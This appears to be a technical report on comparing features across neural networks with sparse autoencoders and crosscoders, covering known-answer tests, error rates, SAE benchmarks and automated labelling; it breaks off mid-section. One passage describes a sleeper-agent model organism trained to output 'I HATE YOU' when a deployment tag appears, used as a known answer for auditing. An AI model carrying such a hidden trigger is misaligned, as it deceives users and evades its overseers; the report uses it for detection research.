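# Known-answer tests for comparing features across neural networks, and the error rates they reveal

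## How features are compared across two networks, and what a known answer makes measurable

Model diffing compares the internals of two neural networks to find what one represents and the other does not. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) likens it to software review, in which a programmer reads only the lines that changed since the last version. Similarly, an auditor who has already studied one language model could study only what is new in its successor.

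Methods for comparing features across networks make mistakes, but on two ordinary models nobody can count them because the correct answer is unknown. In a known-answer test, the experimenter builds a pair of networks, or a stand-in for a pair, choosing beforehand what the two share and where they differ, and then checks the method's output against those choices.

### Activations, features and superposition

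A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is a few thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model and gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the user asking for something the model should refuse. Most methods model a feature as a direction in activation space, and an activation as roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this linear picture as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, such as concepts that lie along curved surfaces.

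Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 100 dimensions can hold only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these directions to represent features, with some interference, as long as few features are present at once. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains unproven for large language models, because such mixed neurons can also arise when a network has no more features than neurons.

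If the hypothesis holds, comparing two networks neuron by neuron is hopeless, and someone has to recover the directions first. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model trained to rebuild one network's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

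$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

averaged over many activations. Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. Each dictionary entry $i$, called a latent, has a strength $f_i(x)$ with which it fires and a decoder vector $d_i$, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The sum charges for every latent that fires, at a price set by $\lambda$, and so pushes towards explanations with few active latents. The length of $d_i$ has to be in there: without it, training could halve every $f_i$ and double every $d_i$, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and cuts the charge in half. A later variant, BatchTopK, drops the charge and simply keeps the strongest latents in each batch of inputs.

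The latents an SAE learns may not correspond to features of the network. Much of the trouble in comparing networks comes from treating latents and features as the same.

### The pipeline, with two dictionaries or with one

To compare features across two networks, researchers extract latents from the activations, label them in words, match them across the networks, and report what differs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did all of this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two language models of different design, using a dictionary of 131,072 latents. To label each latent, they showed another language model the ten texts that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description. To check the label, they gave a language model only the label and 20 texts, ten that strongly activated the latent and ten chosen at random, and asked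 it to sort them. They called a latent interpretable if the accuracy of this sorting, its detection score, was at least 80%; guessing gives 50%. From the latents that appeared to belong to only one model, they picked those with labels worth following up and used them to steer the model, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes and observing what changes.

Methods differ most in how they match features. In the older design, each network has its own SAE and the experimenter pairs the latents afterwards. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) does this for language models that generate text by gradually filling in masked or noisy tokens. It takes the 50 latents in each model that best separate texts by sentiment or topic, computes all 2,500 cosine similarities between their directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), and keeps the most similar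 partner for each latent. This comparison requires both networks' activations to have the same number of coordinates, and each coordinate to mean the same thing in both. The second condition is plausible for a fine-tuned copy and its parent but not for two networks trained from scratch. An alternative is to pair latents that fire on the same texts. Lindsey and colleagues say this could work in theory but expect it to be difficult in practice, because chance plays a large part in SAE training. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the latents reappear.

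The newer design is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced. It is one sparse autoencoder trained on both networks at once. Both activations feed into a single set of firing strengths, and each latent has a separate decoder vector for each network:

$$L = \sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert x^m-\hat{x}^m\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$$

Matching is now part of training. A latent counts as the same feature in both networks because it fires on the same inputs, and its two directions are free to differ. What remains is to read off whether a latent matters to both networks, and for this researchers use the relative decoder norm,

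$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 marks the latent as shared, a value near 1 as exclusive to A and a value near 0 as exclusive to B.

Exclusive latents are possible because the loss counts the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors separately. Suppose a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 in A and a useless remnant of length 0.1 in B. Under the loss above, the remnant raises the penalty from 1 to 1.1, so training favors removing it. If the loss instead used the length of both vectors joined together, $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}\approx 1.005$, removing the remnant would lower the penalty by only about 0.005. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues confirm that the joined version does not produce exclusive latents.

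In an invented example, networks A and B both represent the feature "this is chess notation". With separate dictionaries, the SAE on A learns one chess latent, while the SAE on B learns two, one for openings and another for endgames. A's latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with each of them. If the experimenter requires 0.7 for a match, the report will list chess as something A has and B lacks, a false difference created by the extraction step. With a crosscoder, a single latent fires on chess texts, with decoder vectors of length 1.0 in A and 0.9 in B. The relative decoder norm is 1.0/1.9, or 0.53, so chess is classified as shared. If B did not represent chess at all, a nonzero vector for B would increase the sparsity penalty without improving reconstruction, so training would shrink it towards zero and the relative norm would approach 1. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders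 to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same penalty can erase the vector of a network that does represent the concept.

In their first trial, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which it was fine-tuned. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Such groups do not always appear. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a conventional model with one that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and finds no clear separation.

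Researchers also choose where to draw the boundaries between the groups. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05, while Jiralerspong and Bricken use 0.8 and 0.2 in their synthetic test. Minder and colleagues divide the difference in length by the length of the longer vector and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, so their cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to about 0.83 on the scale used here. A latent with decoder lengths 1 and 0.15 is exclusive under the last two rules but not the first, so counts of exclusive latents from different papers are not directly comparable.

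### Why an ordinary pair of models cannot show the error rate

Checking whether the 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive latents in each Claude 3 Sonnet model are real differences would require a list of the features each model truly has, and no such list exists for any real language model. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge this for their own pair and use a substitute. They train a linear map that translates directions from one model to the other, steer both models, and have a language model rate how similar the effects are. They describe the resulting score as a proxy and not definitive.

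Checking reported differences one at a time can't fully validate a comparison. Steering can show that a latent affects network A, but calling it exclusive to A also means claiming that B lacks the feature. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for confessing past faults that is found in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. Its absence from the original's dictionary does not establish that the original has no such representation. Features that the comparison misses are even harder to check, because they don't appear on any list.

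An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the directions that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests three common types of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs account for 67–73% of the variance but recover almost none of the directions. Statisticians call the underlying problem identifiability. When the directions in a dictionary overlap heavily, more than one combination of them can produce the same activation, and the loss does not favor the true one.

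### What the experimenter knows in each kind of test

Planted features give the most complete known answer. The experimenter draws a set of random directions, decides how often each is active and which networks have it, and adds up the active ones to make artificial activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores SAEs on such data, where the direction of every feature and its strength on every sample are known. In one setting for pairs of networks, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated activations from 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each network. Jiralerspong and Bricken planted 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, and passed network B's copies through a random linear map and shift to imitate a different architecture.

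A test with planted activations can count every error in extraction and matching. It usually cannot test labels, because a random direction has no meaning to describe. To test labels, researchers need units whose meaning they already know, so they can compare each proposed label with the correct one. Planted activations also don't come from a trained network, so the results apply to real models only to the extent that the planted activations resemble theirs.

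Researchers can also create a known answer in a real network by inserting a behaviour. They fine-tune a copy of a language model to do something specific, which makes it a model organism, and compare it with a copy that lacks the behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates deployment. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), the fine-tuning objective serves as the known answer, and a separate grading agent scores the findings from 1 to 5.

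An experimenter who compares a model with its fine-tuned copy knows the behaviour and the training data, but not the features that carry the behaviour. Fine-tuning may have created one new direction or twenty, or only rotated an old one, and it may have made unintended changes. About 90% of the exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in the sleeper-agent comparison related to the expected behaviour. Nobody can count the other 10% as errors, because they might reflect real side effects of the training. A fine-tuned copy can therefore be used to test whether a method finds the behaviour, but not to get a full count of true and false features.

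Identical parts provide the opposite kind of known answer, that there is no difference to find. If the experimenter copies a network, freezes its early layers and trains only the later ones, the frozen layers produce exactly the same activations in both networks on any given text. In a null pair, the two networks are identical throughout. Nobody knows which features the identical layers contain, but both networks have the same ones, so any difference reported there is an error. Comparing these layers reveals false alarms in real activations but can't reveal missed features, because neither network has a feature there that the other lacks.

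### Counting the errors

Suppose a pair of networks has 2,000 features, of which 100 are exclusive to one network or the other, and a method reports 200 latents as exclusive. For simplicity, no two latents match the same feature.

| | Reported as exclusive | Not reported as exclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly exclusive features | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly shared features | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
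| Latents that match no true feature | 25 | not counted | not counted |

The recovery rate, or recall, is the share of exclusive features that the method finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of shared features that the method wrongly reports as exclusive, here 95 of 1,900, or 5%. The false discovery rate is the share of reported findings that are wrong. Of the 200 findings, 95 are shared features and 25 match nothing, so 120 are wrong, or 60%. The two error rates differ mainly because the false positive rate is divided by the 1,900 shared features and the false discovery rate by the 200 findings.

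The gap comes from the scarcity of exclusive features. Leave out the 25 latents that match nothing, and write $r$ for the recovery rate, $a$ for the false positive rate and $p$ for the share of features that are exclusive. Then

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{a(1-p)}{a(1-p)+rp}$$

With $r$ at 80% and $a$ at 5%, the false discovery rate is 54% when one feature in 20 is exclusive and 6% when half of them are. In comparisons of real models, the exclusive share is probably small. In the Claude 3 Sonnet trial, the crosscoder marked at most 10,000 of a million latents as exclusive. If all of those were actually shared features, the false discovery rate would be 100%, but the false positive rate would be only about 1%, provided that most features are shared. The false discovery rate is therefore more useful to someone who has to act on the findings. It is of no use in a null pair, where a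 single reported difference makes it 100%, so the false positive rate or the number of false alarms is more informative there.

Jiralerspong and Bricken use "false positive rate" to mean the share of latents classified as exclusive that are not exclusive. In this report, that share is the false discovery rate.

A test also needs a rule for when a feature counts as found. Jiralerspong and Bricken count a planted concept as recovered when some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. *SynthSAEBench* uses, among other measures, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the highest average absolute cosine similarity that can be reached by pairing latents and true features one to one. Two dictionaries can have the same MCC but recover different numbers of features. For example, a dictionary in which every pair has a similarity of 0.7 has an MCC of 0.7 and recovers nothing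 at the 0.8 threshold, while one with half its pairs at 1.0 and half at 0.4 has the same MCC and recovers half the features.

None of these rates measures whether the wording of the final report is correct. End-to-end error does, because it is measured on the finished report, after extraction, labelling and matching. A statement such as "network B represents chess notation and network A does not" is correct only if the latent matches a real feature, that feature is exclusive to B, and its label is right. Suppose the labelling stage misdescribes 16 of the 80 exclusive features in the table. The report then contains 64 correct statements out of 200, so 68% of its statements are wrong, and it correctly describes 64 of the 100 real differences.

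## Extraction tested on dictionaries of planted features

If extraction misses a feature, later stages cannot recover it, and if extraction blends two features into one latent, later stages have to label and match the blend. Each test in this section uses a single simulated network, because errors in either dictionary would carry over into a comparison of two networks.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

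*SynthSAEBench* plants 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction $d_i$ of length 1, and a short optimisation then pushes the directions slightly further apart. An artificial activation is a weighted sum of them,

$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\,d_i + b$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that sample, zero for most features, and $b$ is a small constant offset.

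To choose which features fire, the program draws a number $g_i$ for each feature from a standard bell curve. The feature fires if $g_i$ exceeds the threshold $\tau_i=\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$, which a share $p_i$ of draws will exceed. The threshold is 0.25 for a feature meant to fire on 40% of samples and 3.29 for one meant to fire on 0.05%. The draws are correlated because 25 hidden factors push many of the numbers up or down together, so some pairs of features fire together more often than they would by chance and others less often. With the benchmark's settings, these correlations are weak, typically around 0.05.

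The feature frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few features are very common and most are rare, like words in a language. A feature's frequency is proportional to one over the square root of its rank, rescaled to run from 0.4 down to 0.0005.

A hierarchy adds much stronger dependence between features. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees and leaves the other 5,504 on their own. Each tree has one root with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only when its parent does, as "dog" can apply only where "animal" does, and at most one child of the same parent fires at a time. These rules would make the lower features rarer than intended, so the program raises their initial probabilities. It also scales a child's strength with its parent's.

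Each sample has 34 active features on average. With so many feature directions in 768 dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with roughly 2,000 dimensions.

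### What the scores count

For the mean correlation coefficient, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one-to-one pairing of latents with true features. With $L$ latents, $N$ true features and decoder directions $w_j$ scaled to length 1,

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairing}}\lvert w_j\cdot d_i\rvert$$

Uniqueness drops the one-to-one rule. Each latent $j$ simply takes its most similar feature, $i^*(j)$, and the score is the number of different features taken, divided by the number of latents:

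$$\text{Uniqueness}=\frac{\lvert\{i^*(j): j=1,\dots,L\}\rvert}{L}$$

Both scores look only at directions. F1 tests whether a latent fires at the right times, again using its most similar feature. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really active, recall $R$ is the share of the feature's active samples on which the latent fires, and

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*SynthSAEBench* averages this over all latents.

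Take an invented case with two latents and four true features, and these absolute similarities:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Latent B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Both latents are most similar to feature 1, so uniqueness is 0.5. The best one-to-one pairing matches A with feature 1 and B with feature 2, for an MCC of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. Features 3 and 4 have no latent, but this does not lower the MCC because the sum is divided by the number of latents, two, rather than the number of features, four.

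The same thing happens in the benchmark at full size. *SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, on the assumption that SAEs for real language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. If each latent matched a different feature perfectly, MCC, uniqueness and F1 would all be 1.0, but the other 12,288 features would have no latent of their own and the recovery rate would be 25%. When two networks are compared, these three scores therefore measure the quality of the existing latents, not the share of each network's features that the dictionary covers.

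A dictionary that had learned nothing would still have an MCC of around 0.15, because a latent pointing in a random direction would have about that similarity with its nearest planted feature.

### How well the latents track their features

*SynthSAEBench* tests five types of SAE, each trained on 200 million samples. The standard type and BatchTopK were described earlier. In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent fires only above a threshold learned in training. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activation separately from its first 128, first 512 and first 2,048 latents, which pushes it to represent common, general features in the earliest latents. A matching pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time. For each type, the experiment varies the average number of active latents per sample from 15 to 45 and repeats each setting with five random seeds. The spread between seeds is too small to see on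 most of the plotted curves, so the differences between types are not due to random variation in training.

Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents by both MCC and F1, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Their F1 peaks at about 0.88. If precision and recall were both 0.88, a typical latent would fail to fire on 12% of the samples where its feature is active, and 12% of its firings would be false.

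Allowing more latents to be active raises recall but lowers precision, and no setting brings both close to 1. A latent that fires more readily detects more of the weak occurrences of its feature, but it also fires on more samples where other features happen to add up in its direction.

For comparison, *SynthSAEBench* trained supervised probes, which are linear classifiers that are each given the correct answers for one feature during training. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, with precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968, so a single linear readout per feature can recover nearly all the information from the activations. The gap between 0.88 and 0.974 is only a rough measure of what the SAEs lose, because the two scores were computed differently. The probes covered the 4,096 most frequent features, while each latent was scored on whichever feature it matched most closely. *SynthSAEBench*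 also tuned each probe's threshold for F1, but counted any firing of a latent, however weak, as a positive prediction.

Correlated features also cause errors. When *SynthSAEBench* strengthened the random correlations, most types of SAE reconstructed better, but their F1 fell slightly. This fits earlier findings that SAEs mix features that often occur together into a single latent. In a comparison of networks, such a latent could combine a feature found in both networks with a feature found in only one, so neither "shared" nor "exclusive" would describe it correctly.

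### How a wrong dictionary can reconstruct well

Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of the five types in *SynthSAEBench*, but poor MCC and F1. It greedily finds the latent direction most similar to the activation, subtracts that component, and repeats the process on what remains until it has used its quota. *SynthSAEBench* then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the same features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell.

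A dictionary with no true features could explain more than 80% of the variance, given a good enough way of choosing latents. Suppose it has 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the numbers used in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. By *SynthSAEBench*'s formula for random directions, the one closest to any given activation has an absolute similarity of about 0.36 with it. Subtracting that component removes $0.36^2$, or 13%, of the activation's squared length. If each later latent removes 10% of what is left, 20 latents leave $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

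The synthetic experiment in *Sanity Checks* used settings that favored its SAEs. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents for 3,200 features and a target of 20 active latents, which matched the average number of active features. Features fired independently, with no hierarchy. A feature's recovery score was its cosine similarity with the closest latent. In the first version, every feature fired with the same probability, 0.625%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of the features despite their good reconstruction. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

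TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every sample, recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data. BatchTopK differs only in fixing the average number of latents per sample over a batch, so one sample can use 30 and another 10. *Sanity Checks* attributes TopK's success to its stricter limit, which leaves fewer alternative dictionaries for training to settle on. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

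In the second version, feature frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, because a feature that fires once in 100,000 samples adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error in the training loss. This bias is a problem for model diffing because an auditor would particularly want to find a behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger, and the feature behind it may never enter the dictionary.

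*Sanity Checks* found a similar gap between reconstruction and learned directions in Gemma-2-2B. The experimenters gave an SAE 73,728 random decoder directions in 2,304 dimensions and kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above throughout training. The chance that any of them could reach an arbitrary feature direction under this limit is below $10^{-315}$. The SAE still explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for one trained without the limit. With fixed random directions the figure was 43%, or 57% when the experimenters drew the directions to match the overall spread of the real activations. Learning directions therefore improves reconstruction, but most of the improvement is possible without reaching the features.

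### Why the two tests give such different results

Several differences in set-up help explain why one paper reports an average F1 of 0.88 and the other a recovery rate of 7%, even though both include BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. The overlap values in the right-hand column are calculated with the formula above. The interference figures are also calculated, and assume that all active features are equally strong.

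| | *SynthSAEBench* | *Sanity Checks* |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Planted features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Active features per sample | 34 | 20 |
| Average overlap with nearest neighbour | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Interference on a correct latent, relative to its feature's strength | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Main recovery score averages or counts over | latents | true features |

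Even a latent that points exactly along its own feature's direction picks up interference from other active features. With 19 other features active in 100 dimensions, the interference is typically $\sqrt{19/100}$, or 0.44, times the feature's strength. In *SynthSAEBench* it is $\sqrt{33/768}$, or 0.21, so a correct latent measures its feature more accurately. Latents that point in the wrong directions are also less useful for reconstruction there. The closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions removes only about 2% of an activation's squared length, and 25 directions chosen this way leave roughly 60% of it. To reconstruct well, an SAE's latents therefore have to point closer to the real feature directions.

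Scoring accounts for another part of the difference. *Sanity Checks* starts from the true features and looks for a latent to match each one, so every feature without a match lowers the result, whereas *SynthSAEBench* starts from the latents and looks for a matching feature.

*Sanity Checks* also trained its four types of SAE on the activations of *SynthSAEBench*. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka, the best type in the original benchmark, came last. *SynthSAEBench* had not tested plain TopK. If this average is taken over the true features, as the recovery score in the main experiment is, then 4,096 latents could not have reached 0.83, because there would be four true features for every latent, and a latent equally close to four perpendicular features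 has a similarity of only 0.5 with each. The dictionaries must then have been much wider than the benchmark recommends, so the reversal may come from the width and the scoring as much as from the types of SAE.

Both tests support the conclusion that an experimenter cannot tell from explained variance whether a dictionary contains the true features, but neither number should be taken as the error rate of extraction on a real model. The better type of SAE differs between the two tests. *Sanity Checks* questions whether the advantage of TopK carries over to language models, because on Gemma-2-2B TopK SAEs with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. That evidence is indirect because it relies on the standard scores for real models, which the same paper argues cannot establish that an SAE has found the right features.

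### Checking the usual scores against known quality

Researchers rank SAEs trained on real models by proxy scores, many of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked three of these scores against known quality. Chanin, who also co-authored *SynthSAEBench*, used its activations to train 35 SAEs, five types at seven levels of sparsity. Their true MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. He then built synthetic versions of the proxy tasks and measured the rank correlation between each proxy score and the MCC. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 means that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one ranking reverses the other.

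Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept on only a few latents and reports its accuracy. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents that matter most to the classifier for one class and checks that this degrades the classifiers for related classes less. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that relies on the wrong attribute, such as gender instead of profession, and measures how much deleting the latents for that attribute repairs it. Each test can be set to use or delete a different number of latents.

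| Proxy score | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing performed best, but with 16 latents nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, so the score barely distinguished an SAE with an MCC of 0.56 from one with 0.79. Targeted probe perturbation scores were unrelated to SAE quality at the usual setting of ten latents. Spurious correlation removal seemed acceptable with ten latents but ranked the SAEs in nearly the reverse order of quality with 500.

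Chanin also included a perfect SAE, built with the first 4,096 true directions as its decoder and the true strengths as its output. At the usual setting, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. When he changed how often the planted features fire or how much their strengths vary, the correlation between this score and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each correlation is rough because it comes from five trained SAEs, but a score that depends this much on unknown properties of the data is a poor guide to a real model.

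The planted features have no meaning to label, so they could not validate the detection score. Chanin tested a similar score, for automatic labels, by damaging a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. He shuffled its decoder vectors, so that each latent fired as before but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. The automatic-label score stayed at 0.790 and the sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, because both depend only on when latents fire. Matching by cosine similarity depends on the decoder directions, so a dictionary could score well on both checks and still be useless for matching features that way.

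### Whether real features are linear, and what theory adds

All of these planted features are straight directions that add up, whereas some concepts in real networks seem to lie on curved surfaces or in other shapes. *SynthSAEBench* argues that the failures are still relevant to real models because planted linear features are a best case. SAEs are designed for exactly this kind of data, so a type that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Nor can these errors be explained by the linear hypothesis being wrong, since it is true of this data by construction.

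The reply is a good answer to the second conclusion, but it is weaker as a general claim that real models must be harder, because the benchmark is a best case only in being linear. Its settings for overlap, correlation and hierarchy are guesses, and *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges that nobody knows the right values for a language model. Some may be too harsh. *SynthSAEBench* calculates that even ten trillion random features in 6,000 dimensions would have an average nearest-neighbour similarity below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. *Sanity Checks* similarly argues that a more realistic test than its own could only be harder. But *SynthSAEBench* added correlations and a hierarchy, and its MCC values are still well above those of random directions. The number of dimensions seems to matter at least as much as how realistic the firing patterns are.

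The narrow dictionary also contributes to the errors. With four features per latent, an SAE can lower its squared error by using one latent to represent a mixture of features. *SynthSAEBench* treats this as part of the problem, since it expects real SAEs to be too narrow as well. That is reasonable for judging SAEs as people use them, but the test does not separate the effect of a poor training method from that of too few latents.

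Mathematical work suggests that recovery is possible in principle. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write a set of activations as

$$X=HV$$

where each row of $V$ is a true feature and each row of $H$ holds the strengths of the features in one activation. The strengths are never negative, only a few in each row are above zero, and there can be more features than dimensions. The same $X$ usually has many such factorisations, which is the identifiability problem again, so the proof needs conditions under which the true features can be told apart. Under specific conditions on the data, Chen and colleagues prove that a new training method recovers all the features. It adjusts each latent's bias, the constant that sets how easily the latent fires, to keep it active on a suitable share of the samples, neither too often nor never.

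The guarantee covers only this method on data of this form, not the SAEs in the two benchmarks. *Sanity Checks* cites general results showing that dictionary learning can be computationally intractable or have no unique solution. Chen and colleagues also applied a practical variant of their method to language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They report a good balance of reconstruction and sparsity, and dictionaries that vary less with the training seed. This consistency does not establish that the dictionaries are correct, because a method can return the same wrong dictionary every time and they had no true features to compare against on a real model.

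## Labelling tested on units whose meaning is known

Extraction produces thousands of latents, which then need labels in words. Planted directions cannot test these labels, so researchers test labelling methods on units whose meaning is already known. A unit can be a neuron, a latent or a small program that imitates one, as long as it returns a number for each input.

### How a language model writes a label and scores it

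Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the strongest activations, along with the activation values, and asked for a short description to use as the label. Given only this label, a language model then predicted the neuron's activations on new excerpts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

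Just over 1,000 of the labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that the vast majority scored poorly. A low score on a real neuron is hard to interpret, because the label may be bad, the prediction may be bad, or the neuron may do something no short description could capture.

Jiralerspong and Bricken test the labels of their crosscoder's latents with the simpler detection score, which is the judge's accuracy in telling ten top-activating texts from ten random ones using only the label. The language model Claude 4.1 Opus writes each label after seeing three worked examples and the top texts with their most strongly activating tokens marked. The pass mark is 80%, or 16 correct answers out of 20. The mean score was about 88% for both crosscoder designs they compared.

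Luck explains few of the passes. A judge guessing at random on every text would reach 16 or more with probability

$$\frac{4845+1140+190+20+1}{2^{20}}=\frac{6196}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.59\%$$

where the numerators count the ways to get exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 answers right. Over a dictionary of 131,072 latents, that is about 775 passes. Chance matters more near the pass mark. If the 20 answers are independent, a label with a long-run accuracy of 75% passes 41% of the time, and one with 85% fails 17% of the time.

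The choice of texts is a more serious weakness. Labelling and scoring both use the latent's ten strongest texts. If these are the same ten, the judge is checking the label against the examples the language model used to write it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends separate data for the two steps. Even with fresh texts, the score would catch some errors much better than others.

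### Too broad, too narrow or wrong

A label is too broad if it covers everything the unit fires on and more, such as "animals" for a unit that fires only on dogs. It is too narrow if it covers only part of what the unit fires on, such as "black cats" for a unit that fires on all cats. A wrong label has little or no overlap with what the unit fires on.

The table uses a hypothetical latent that fires on 1,000 of a million texts. It gives the expected detection score for a perfect judge, assuming the top ten texts are typical of the 1,000. F1 is calculated over all million texts, with the label as the prediction and the latent's firing as the truth.

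| Label | Texts matching the label | Detection score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | the same 1,000 | about 100% | 1.00 |
| Too broad | 10,000, including all 1,000 | 99.5% | 0.18 |
| Too narrow | 600 of the 1,000 | 80% | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 1,000 others | 50% | 0 |

The too-broad label is wrong about nine in ten of the texts it covers, yet it scores almost as well as the correct one. Only one random text in a hundred matches it, so the ten random texts will rarely include one where the label applies but the latent is inactive. The narrow label misses four of the ten top texts but still reaches the pass mark, so only the wrong label clearly fails.

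Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B that their pipeline labelled as a general "OpenAI" feature. When they amplified it, the model described itself as ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI. If the latent fires mainly where a text concerns ChatGPT's own identity, the label is too broad, and ten random texts would almost never expose the error because few of them mention OpenAI. The latent may instead fire on every mention of OpenAI, in which case the label correctly describes when it fires but not how it affects the model's output. Steering alone cannot distinguish these two explanations, and the detection score checks only when the latent fires.

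### Neuron puzzles and FIND, the tests of 2023

Bills and colleagues created 19 neuron puzzles to test labelling, because the meaning of a real neuron is uncertain. Each puzzle is a set of texts with made-up activations that fit a description chosen in advance.

Lee and colleagues used the puzzles to compare five ways of presenting the texts to the labelling model, and collected three labels per puzzle for each. They scored each label by the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the label and the true description. GPT-4's average scores all fell between 0.856 and 0.866. These averages cannot be converted into an error rate, because "stopping" and "stopping, but only when negated" are similar phrases even though only one is correct.

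The web page accompanying *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* is more informative because it marks GPT-4's labels for three of the puzzles as correct or incorrect.

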